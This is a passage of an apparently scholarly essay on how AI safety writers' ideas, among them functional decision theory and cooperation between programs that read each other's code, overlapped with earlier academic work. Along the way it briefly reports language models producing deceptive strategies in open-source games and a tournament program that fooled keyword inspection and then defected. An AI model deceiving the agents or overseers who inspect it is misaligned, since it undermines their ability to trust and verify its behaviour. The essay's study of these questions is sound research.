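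Schwarz's plainest objection to FDT is about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left a refuser alone. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the threat has already been made, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

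Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay blackmail depends on how often the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse by mistake, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100, so the agent would pay.

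Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. If a causal agent and an FDT agent both face a blackmailer, the causal agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. FDT agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. He accepts that purely selfish FDT agents would often do better on average across a population, but prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

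One of his cases goes further. Suppose having children would make your life miserable, and your father, who followed FDT, faced the same choice. If FDT had advised against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than never have existed. FDT therefore tells you to have children. Your decision cannot affect your father's, and nobody is rewarding you for being predictable, so the usual defence that FDT agents end up richer does not obviously help here.

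Schwarz also raises a more technical objection, based on the gap in the theory. FDT has the agent suppose that FDT recommends two boxes, which is mathematically false. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes", which could have been true. This would avoid the impossibility, but it would also bring FDT much closer to Fisher's theory.

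He adds that designers can get similar behaviour without a new decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as its own, and it will refuse blackmail if it has enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. Neither change would make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

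His criticism of the paper's quality was separate from these disagreements, since he is rarely convinced even by papers that deserve publication. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard.

Much of the confusion was over the definition of FDT. In some passages, the agent supposes that it performs an act, and in others that FDT recommends the act. The two suppositions differ in the blackmail case, where refusing looks good because the imagined agent is never threatened and so never refuses. On the first reading, FDT would be a form of causal decision theory, since Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper had all asked what would happen if the agent performed the act. The paper also claims that a representation theorem by the philosopher James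 Joyce carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubted this, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities, and supposing a mathematical falsehood probably makes them incoherent.

He found much of the criticism of causal and evidential theory unoriginal or mistaken. He also complained that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and the proposal in *Morals by Agreement*, neither of which the paper mentioned. He denied that the journal had rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

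Despite the complaint about citations, MIRI's researchers knew of at least some of the relatives. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) had already listed Meacham's and Spohn's papers in its references. The public FDT paper cites both in a single sentence, along with Drescher and a 1994 article by Gauthier, but does not explain how FDT differs from any of them. Schwarz had asked for such an explanation for Fisher and Gauthier.

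### Cheating Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein (2017), was the first paper to present FDT under that name. MIRI announced it in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017). The paper takes its title from a problem by Gibbard and Harper, in which Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted, without error, which city you will be in. You value your life at $1,000 and can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

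A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, she thinks she would survive in Aleppo, and if she expects to flee, she thinks she would survive in Damascus. Joyce's solution is for her to keep revising her expectations until neither option looks better. That happens when she gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying:

- Stay: 0.4995 × $1,000 = $499.50
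- Flee: 0.5005 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.50

Soares and Levinstein assume that she then tosses a mental coin with these odds, and that Death has predicted the toss too. She dies either way, and almost half the time she also wastes a dollar on fleeing. An FDT agent imagines Death's appointment book changing with its choice, so it sees that fleeing is useless and stays.

A further variant, based on work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is more damaging to causal decision theory. For $1, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the causal agent a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. The coin would give her a real 50% chance of survival, but she turns it down because, by her own evaluation, she already has about that chance without it. Causal decision theorists may reply that she evaluates the coin correctly, and Schwarz says most of them deny that their theory gets such cases wrong.

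The conference version describes FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to timeless decision theory, and cites Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier for related ideas. The final version, by Levinstein and Soares (2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal.

This paper's narrower aim may have helped it succeed. Soares and Levinstein work through Joyce's treatment of unstable problems before criticizing it, and they explicitly leave logical counterfactuals and the similarity of algorithms to future work. Having a professional philosopher as co-author probably also helped the paper meet the standards that Schwarz described. The acknowledgement of earlier work is unlikely to explain the paper's success, because the public version of the rejected paper makes it in nearly the same sentence.

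### The Bomb

The best-known counterexample to FDT comes from a forum post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). In it, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have left that box empty. She left a note explaining all this.

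FDT tells you to take Left. An agent whose function outputs "Right" always loses $100. An agent whose function outputs "Left" loses nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case it burns. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, Left has the smaller expected loss whenever

D ÷ 10²⁴ < 100,

or D is less than 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb and know exactly what each choice will bring. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcomes should take the best one.

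Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the comments that, as the story is set up, an agent that takes Left will almost never face this situation. Such an agent does better than one that takes Right in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Demski compared complaining about the exception to a gambler complaining that a very good bet looks foolish after it has lost. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by the probabilities before they do.

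But the gambler does not have to place the bet again after seeing it lose, whereas you still have to pick up a box. Demski's answer assumes that the earlier probabilities should govern this later choice. Resolute and sophisticated choosers disagree on the same point, which has little to do with computation. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, at least in its evidential version, would also recommend taking Left. Dai partly conceded the point for humans, because of their indexical values, but not for AI systems.

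Another of MacAskill's arguments does address what is distinctive about FDT. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it means "negative". He concludes that no physical fact determines whether a predictor is running your algorithm, or therefore what FDT tells you to do. Demski accepted that nobody has a satisfactory account of when a physical system is running a given algorithm, but thought we need one anyway, for example to say which systems can suffer.

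MacAskill also doubts that FDT gives the expected answer in most versions of Newcomb's problem. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor might guess your choice from your nationality, without running anything like your algorithm. FDT would then apparently tell you to take both boxes. Demski was willing to accept that verdict in some such cases. He also agreed that the FDT paper should have defined the "fair" problems in which FDT is supposed to do best.

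### Similar ideas in philosophy journals

Some academic work came close to FDT's central idea independently of the safety writers. A reader of Schwarz's post pointed to a 1991 article in *Mind* by the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie argued that if you have a perfect double in identical surroundings, then by killing a bird with a stone you ensure that your double kills one too. He called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem. The case resembles the twin prisoners that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT, but Leslie's doubles are physically alike, while FDT requires only that the two agents compute the same function.

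More recently, Brian Hedden has objected to the word "causal" in causal decision theory. In "Counterfactual Decision Theory" (2023), he argues that an agent should ask what would happen if it acted, which can differ from what its act would cause. If two people each press a button and either press is enough to save a life, one person's press may be a cause of the rescue, even though the rescue would have happened without it. In a deterministic world, if you had acted differently, the past or the laws of nature would have been different, but your act causes neither. Schwarz had credited John Collins with a similar complaint about the theory's name.

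Hedden agrees with FDT that a choice can matter non-causally. But he develops a view that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper stated in the 1970s, which still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem on the usual reading of counterfactuals. This view has no counterpart to FDT's node for a function's output, and it does not treat an agent and its predictor as two instances of one computation.

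## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

Under functional decision theory, two copies of a program cooperate because they share a computation. Economists had studied a closely related question since 1984, asking how a game changes when each player submits a program to play for them and the programs can read each other's code. AI safety writers took up the same question around 2010. They later found and cited the economists' work, and they also proved new theorems about the question.

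### Programs that recognize themselves

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's listed first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

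Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players in the same position should each cooperate, because they will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. Howard wanted to make sense of this argument. Almost thirty years after Howard's article, Yudkowsky and Soares used nearly the same comparison, with calculators in place of students.

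To test the argument, Howard replaced the players with computer programs that receive each other's code, an idea he credited to the economist Ken Binmore. If each program simulates the other to predict its move, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program finishes. Howard also imagined a fast program that always has time to work out a slower one's move and then copies it. He observed that the slower program effectively faces Newcomb's problem and does best by cooperating.

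Howard's main proposal was a program he called MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later writers call it CliqueBot. Suppose five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect all play one another once. Each CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect and the switcher would get at most 1 point instead of 2.

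A program can't recognize itself by storing a full copy of its own code, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's program instead stores the text of its instructions once, in quotation marks. It checks whether the opponent's code is that text followed by the same text in quotation marks. Only an identical program passes. Programmers call this kind of self-reference quining.

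In the chapter *Computability Restraints*, Ariel Rubinstein (1998) presented Howard's program and pointed out that similar programs could sustain many outcomes in other two-player games. Tennenholtz (2004) gave the idea its usual name in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for any number of players, so called because it resembles the older folk theorems about repeated games. A player's threat point is the most she can get when all the others try to hold her payoff down. If the players can reach a set of payoffs by choosing independently, with or without randomizing, and it gives each player at least her threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it.

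In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat point is 1. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three quarters of the time. Row then gets 1.5 on average and Column gets 2.25. The players can sustain this by both submitting the same program, which plays the strategy of the player it represents and defects if the other program is different. Row has no reason to submit anything else, since she would then get at most 1. The theorem therefore allows lopsided bargains as well as fair ones, and it doesn't specify which the players should choose.

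All these programs require an exact match. Howard pointed out that if someone inserts a few extra spaces into his program, each version will cooperate with copies of itself but not with the other version. He suggested comparing only the parts of the code that handle the prisoner's dilemma, but those parts would still have to match. Looser comparisons make cheating easier. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, described a tournament from about 2014 in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winning program contained the right words but defected anyway.

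### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

LessWrong's writers wanted AIs to cooperate even if different people had built them. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI cooperate if and only if it expects the other AI to match its choice, whichever choice it makes. In a 2010 forum post, *AI cooperation in practice*, Vladimir Slepnev wrote that the LessWrong writers knew how to make this work only by quining, which would not work between a human-made AI and an alien one.

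Slepnev's alternative was a program that searches through every proof up to an enormous length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its choice will match its opponent's, and otherwise it defects. Slepnev thought that two such programs would cooperate, but had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned that the proof of this might be wrong. Some commenters expected such a search to become circular and fail.

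The idea was sound. Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues developed it at a MIRI workshop and published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's proof system never proves a falsehood, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. The 2013 forum post announcing their work credits Slepnev with the algorithm.

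When FairBot plays itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with its code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which occurs. According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that sentence only when it can already prove P, although one might expect it to be able to do so for any P.

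Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. The formal system can verify step 1 from FairBot's code, so it proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The two programs do not have to be identical. Let A mean that the first program cooperates and B that the second does, and write □A for "there is a proof of A". The programs' code guarantees that □A → B and □B → A. From a proof of "A and B" one can extract a proof of each part, so

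□(A and B) → (A and B),

and Löb's theorem gives "A and B". Two FairBots in different programming languages will therefore cooperate, and in many cases so will two that use different proof systems.

Rubinstein considered the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" in 1998 and found it problematic. The rule isn't an algorithm, and when both players use it, it doesn't determine which action they take. If its search for proofs has a limit, FairBot avoids both problems by cooperating only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

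FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues compare such a program to a cold virus that happens not to make you seriously ill, to which you owe nothing in return. They designed PrudentBot to defect against unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The unconditional cooperator fails the second test, while FairBot and PrudentBot pass it.

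PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for the second test. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot's second system adds that assumption as an axiom.

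No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program's code. Barasz and colleagues note that the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning reached similar negative results in the early 1990s. Barasz and colleagues also call their set-up artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and might need impossibly long computations.

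### A disputed label

In 2012, between Slepnev's post and the workshop, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute published a forum post listing academic work that overlapped with Yudkowsky's writing. A reader objected that the kind of AI cooperation Yudkowsky discussed "is not the type discussed as 'program equilibrium'". Muehlhauser accepted the correction and changed the post.

The correction was wrong under Tennenholtz's definition. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program, regardless of how the programs reach their decisions. Two FairBots meet this condition, because FairBot defects against any program that defects against it. The paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote also has "Program Equilibrium" in its subtitle.

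The reader may have been thinking of Tennenholtz's examples, which compare code, while Yudkowsky's strategy depends on what the other agent will do. The methods do differ, but academics were also trying to avoid exact matching of code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, looked for combinations of actions consistent with every player's conditional strategy. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such combinations, or none.

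A better reason to separate the two ideas is that in program equilibrium, people choose the programs, and a program can be a simple rule with no goals of its own. Yudkowsky was asking how an AI that makes its own decisions should treat another AI whose reasoning it can inspect. FairBot doesn't answer that question, because it follows a fixed rule and never compares the payoffs of its options. Filan makes much the same point about CliqueBot. The theorems that came out of Yudkowsky's question are therefore about program equilibrium, even though the question went beyond it.

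### Simulation, shorter proofs and language models

FairBot may have to search an immense number of proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation and ends the regress by adding a random chance of stopping. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If ε is 5%, two such programs will simulate each other for about 20 levels on average before one cooperates unconditionally. Each level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

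With Howard's payoffs, an opponent that always defects gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is 5%, it averages 1.1 points, compared with the 2 points it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Howard had also suggested a program that simulates its opponent, but that program stopped simulating after a fixed number of steps and defected. Two copies of it would both reach the limit and defect.

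| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

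In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) designed simulating programs that can sustain many more outcomes. They also proved that such programs cannot sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share random numbers. Researchers describe these equilibria as robust but haven't agreed on a formal definition of robustness, which a game theorist at their conference poster found strange.

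Researchers now often call the field "open-source game theory", a name that Andrew Critch used in the title of a 2019 article. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a length k. One of these programs, DupocBot, is a FairBot with a length limit: it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. They showed that if k is large enough, DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, because it can find a proof within that limit that the copy will cooperate.

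One open question was what DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, does against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem with what they call a transposition argument, and checked their results in the proof-checking language Lean. If both programs have the same limit on proof length, an argument of this kind can rely on the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. The same swap would turn a proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. If DupocBot found the first proof, CupodBot would find the second, and each would then do the opposite of what the other had proved. So neither finds a proof, and DupocBot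 defects and gets 3 points while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

Most real systems can't read each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only probabilities for what their opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. Cooperation also became more common in simulated populations where higher-scoring programs spread.

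Language models can read and write code, so they can now play these games themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models could predict what a program would do, and had them submit their own programs in repeated games. The resulting strategies included both cooperative and deceptive ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) starts from program equilibrium and FairBot, but uses a language model to interpret the opponent's code. This is far more practical than searching for proofs, but it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation because a model can misread a program.

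### Who rediscovered what

Barasz and colleagues credit Howard, Tennenholtz and the economist Preston McAfee with CliqueBot, and Binmore with the idea of players who can read each other's code. They build on this work by proving a result that none of those writers had proved. Later researchers have also cited the earlier work. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), for example, cites McAfee and Howard alongside Barasz and Critch.

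It is less clear what the forum's writers knew in 2010. Slepnev's post treats quining as a familiar method but cites no academic source for it. The writers may have worked out the method themselves, or Slepnev may have left out the reference.

The best-documented rediscovery in this case happened within academia. Just before Howard's article went to print, he learned that McAfee had already established its main result in an unpublished 1984 paper, and he added a note saying so. By Oesterheld's rough count, academics reinvented the setting about three times after McAfee.

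## Why the connections were missed

Safety writers cited earlier academic work in some of the six cases and overlooked it in others. The table lists the first academic statement of each idea, the first version by a safety writer, and who pointed out the overlap. Two of the ideas have two parts with separate histories.

| Idea | First academic statement | First safety statement | Years between | Who noticed the overlap | Type |
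|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that exploit incoherent preferences | Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955 | Omohundro, 2007 | 52 | Omohundro, who named the theorem he used and Green's paper | Use with citation, extended to machines |
| Incomplete preferences as a committee | Aumann, 1962, for one utility function; Ok, 2002, for several | Wentworth, 2019 | 57 and 17 | Thornley and Petersen, 2023, for incomplete preferences in general | Rediscovery, with an extension |
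| Following the plan that looked best in advance | McClennen, 1990, for plans already made; Meacham, 2010, for plans never made | Dai, 2009 | 19, and about 1 the other way | Kollin and Petersen | Independent discovery, with an extension |
| Counting branches that did not occur | Machina, 1989 | Garrabrant, 2022 | 33 | Ihor, 2026, for the link to McClennen | Unclear, with an extension |
| Evaluating dispositions or algorithms instead of acts | Gauthier, 1986 | Yudkowsky, 2010 | 24 | An early LessWrong post; Schwarz, 2018 | Extension, with thin citation |
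| Programs that read each other's code | McAfee, 1984 | Slepnev, 2010 | 26 | Muehlhauser, 2012 | Unclear in 2010; use with citation and extension by 2014 |

The age of the academic work does little to explain why connections were missed. Omohundro named a theorem from 1944, while Wentworth missed papers from 1962 and 2004. Dai could hardly have found Meacham's theory in August 2009, because no journal had published it yet. Kollin later noticed that the journal that eventually published Meacham's article had received it in 2008, so Meacham may have had the idea first, although authors often revise articles after submitting them.

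People who knew the academic work noticed most of the overlaps when they read the safety version. Thornley and Petersen had studied philosophy and also wrote for the forums. Schwarz read the FDT paper because a journal asked him to referee it. A full explanation therefore has to cover why safety writers did not find the earlier work themselves and why so few people could have told them about it.

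### Forum posts and journal papers

Safety writers presented two of the ideas first in forum posts and later in papers, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether the venue mattered. Slepnev's post on cooperating programs cites no academic source for quining, and Dai's post on UDT cites none for planning. The later papers by Barasz and colleagues and by Soares and Levinstein both credit earlier academic work.

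The papers also had more authors and came out years later, so the venue was not the only difference. But anyone who submits to a journal can expect a referee to ask about related work, as Schwarz did. Nobody requires forum writers to look for related work, though they can, as Dai did a month after the UDT post when writing about the absent-minded driver.

Dai avoided journals by choice. On LessWrong, Dai described writing one academic-style paper as an intern in a corporate research department. Someone insisted that Dai withdraw the submission to give them more credit. Two anonymous reviewers then rejected it with comments that seemed to miss the point entirely. Dai's boss said this was normal and that Dai should keep trying other venues. Dai decided to post ideas to mailing lists, forums and a personal home page from then on. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts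 to the Cypherpunks mailing list from 1994 and to three more lists by 2002, so Dai had been posting ideas this way for years before LessWrong existed.

The Singularity Institute published papers, but mainly for reasons other than research. Muehlhauser told a critic on LessWrong that papers attracted busy people and gave the institute credibility, and that almost all of its research happened outside them. He also thought that writing papers pushed authors to connect their claims to existing work. He noted that Yudkowsky's essay on what values to give an AI, by contrast, had no citations, although philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries. Another participant said that a proper literature review avoids reinventing the wheel, and was told that Muehlhauser and his research assistants had this covered, which left the search to someone other than the author. Muehlhauser's list of overlapping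 academic work appeared in 2012, after Dai, Yudkowsky and Slepnev had all written up their ideas.

The habit of working outside journals lasted. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, summarized several conversations with safety researchers outside universities in *Publish or perish* (2023). Asked why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, they gave three reasons:

- They could talk to each other, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.
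- They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger added a thought he called cynical, that not publishing protects a researcher from competition. In this view, outsiders who want to join the work have to approach the people already doing it, and nobody more skilled makes their work obsolete. Commenters replied that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that people avoid writing papers because it is tedious. Krueger answered that researchers could benefit from this protection without intending to create it.

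Krueger's conversations were about machine learning, but the first reason applies equally to decision theory. People who discuss their work only with colleagues learn only what those colleagues know. One commenter on Krueger's post warned that researchers can easily believe they are making progress on something that reviewers would reject as "duplicative of work you're unaware of". Another, in the LessWrong discussion of the post, complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields", and gave the example of forum posts that applied the theory of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had thought of doing so.

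In the same discussion, a researcher who had recently moved from neuroscience to LessWrong defended the forum, arguing that experts discuss journal articles in private but forum posts in public and immediately. This should reveal overlaps sooner, and sometimes it does, but it depends on whether readers know the earlier work. When Wentworth argued that a market has no utility function, a reader called the result original, although Gorman had covered the question in 1953.

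The Alignment Forum, the more selective of the two forums, also made it harder for outside experts to join in. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people become members by earning the trust of existing members, typically by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. An economist who recognized a theorem there would have had to comment on LessWrong or write to the author.

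Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members are expected to read and whom they work with. They expect the effect to be stronger where journals, conferences and departments reinforce the boundaries. The forums had none of these, but they had their own wiki, canonical posts and standard thought experiments, from which a newcomer could learn decision theory without encountering the academic term "resolute".

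### Different words

Anyone looking for earlier work has to guess which words its authors used. The titles of the academic works show which guesses would have succeeded:

| Forum phrase | Words to search for | Title containing them | Academic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | utility, completeness | Aumann's "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" | Richter–Peleg utility |
| Committee of subagents | expected utility, completeness | Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's "Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" | Multi-utility representation |
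| Updateless | rationality, dynamic choice | McClennen's "Rationality and Dynamic Choice" | Resolute choice |
| What you would have precommitted to | binding, consequences | Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" | Cohesive decision theory |
| Geometric rationality | fairness, independence | Fudenberg and Levine's "Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence" | Ex ante fairness |
| Timeless decision theory | disposition, decision theory | Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" | The same as the title |
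| AI cooperation | program, equilibrium | Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" | The same as the title |

Some of these searches would have been easy. Wentworth was writing about preferences that violate completeness, and "completeness" appears in the titles of two of the main papers. The planning literature was harder to find because it uses different words for nearly the same idea. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a forum post, explains UDT in terms of what "you would have pre-committed to" without any observations. Meacham's rule recommends the acts that an agent "would have wanted to bind herself to", so a search for "precommitment" could miss it. No likely search on Newcomb's problem would match the title of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

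Words that the two groups shared also caused confusion. One paper's narrow use of "representative agent" misled people looking for a precedent for Wentworth's market. In the dispute over UDT, "dynamically inconsistent" had different meanings on the forum and in philosophy. A glossary of forum terms would have helped only if readers had looked up words they thought they already knew.

Unfamiliar vocabulary can only have stopped people who searched for earlier work. Wentworth wrote that he didn't know of a standard term for weak utility, so he knew that one might exist, but he published anyway, which was reasonable for a forum post. The vocabulary was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of any need to search.

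### A low opinion of philosophers

In a LessWrong post, Dai blamed Yudkowsky for three harmful "founder effects" in the field. The term comes from biology, where it describes traits that are common in a population because its first few members happened to have them. The first was the plan to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one. The second was the belief that decision theory was the most important unsolved philosophical problem in AI safety. The third was the belief that academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs, and that alignment researchers could solve the necessary problems themselves because the problems were not that hard.

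Dai admitted benefiting from the second and third beliefs, since they gave Dai's ideas an appreciative audience. Dai now thinks the problems are hard, and compared AI companies without professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, strongly disagreed. Kosoy thought that philosophers had lacked the right tools, not that they were unusually bad at their work, and that theoretical computer science now makes many of their problems tractable. Another commenter largely accepted Dai's account but thought slow publication and competition for prestige made academic philosophy unsuited to the task.

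One episode is more direct evidence of how this attitude could lead to reinvention. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky at first held back timeless decision theory to test other people's ability, dropping hints on LessWrong and asking people at the Singularity Institute to work out what he had found. By Dai's account, none of them came close until Dai posted UDT, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with ideas from Dai and other forum members. People who are given a puzzle try to solve it themselves and have little reason to search the existing literature.

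But a low opinion of philosophers could explain only part of the table. Aumann, Ok, Machina and McAfee were economists or game theorists, and safety writers generally used and respected economic theory. Respect for philosophers also did not guarantee that anyone would read them. Before encountering Yudkowsky's posts, Dai had assumed that the academic consensus on Newcomb's problem must be right and had tried to design an updateless theory that would take both boxes, but still did not come across McClennen. Kosoy thought that philosophy lacked the right tools, but used standard academic terms in later work on repeated gambles.

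### What is rational and what to build

A more charitable explanation is that the two groups were asking different questions. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, part of a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that people in both communities disagree about causal and evidential decision theory, but that the split between the communities is mainly over updatelessness. He thinks this split is largely a disagreement about what decision theory is for. If the aim is to write a decision procedure into a machine, he hopes that nobody would choose causal decision theory, since causal decision theorists themselves would expect bad results from it.

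Newcomb's problem shows how a causal decision theorist can hold both views. Suppose she is building a machine that will face the problem tomorrow, and the predictor will examine the machine tonight. Her choice of design will cause the prediction, so by her own theory she should build a machine that takes one box. She can still believe that it will be irrational for the machine to take only one box tomorrow.

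The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who favours causal decision theory, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that committing to a decision theory and later acting on it are different actions. She said causal decision theory can therefore recommend the first and reject the second. Greaves thought a background in decision theory was useful to people working on AI because they learned such distinctions from it.

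In an online question-and-answer session, Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, wondered whether Christiano was being too kind to philosophers. Shlegeris found MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms of FDT unpersuasive, and suspected that academics were less interested in which theory would have good results inside an intelligent agent. A commenter sympathetic to causal decision theory replied that neither they nor the few like-minded people they knew would build an AI that always followed that theory. The commenter distinguished a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes a decision rational, from a decision procedure, a method for making decisions. Safety researchers mostly want procedures, while the philosophical debate is mostly about criteria. The commenter concluded that safety researchers probably had no pressing need to read the academic literature.

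A defender of FDT objected that whether a decision is good should not depend on whether a brain or a computer makes it, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The defender placed MIRI's work in the "success-first" tradition of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, and said the FDT paper had explained its context badly because AI researchers knew the philosophical literature less well. The defender added that MIRI was not very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities.

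The defender also pointed out that the causal designer's machine is not an FDT agent. The designer, like the causal agent in Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, cannot affect predictions that are already fixed, so her ideal machine considers only later ones. Shlegeris called the resulting family of theories "Son of CDT". People who agree to discuss only what to build can therefore still disagree about which machine that should be.

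The difference in aims explains well why many philosophers did not take up UDT, but it explains less well why safety writers overlooked philosophers. McClennen and Gauthier both asked how an agent could do better by keeping to plans and agreements, which is close to what a designer wants to know. The FDT paper presented its theory as an account of rational choice, so its readers had reason to compare it with other such accounts. In the case of Wentworth's committee, the aims did not differ, since he and the economists both wanted to know what could represent incomplete preferences.

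### Why academics paid little attention

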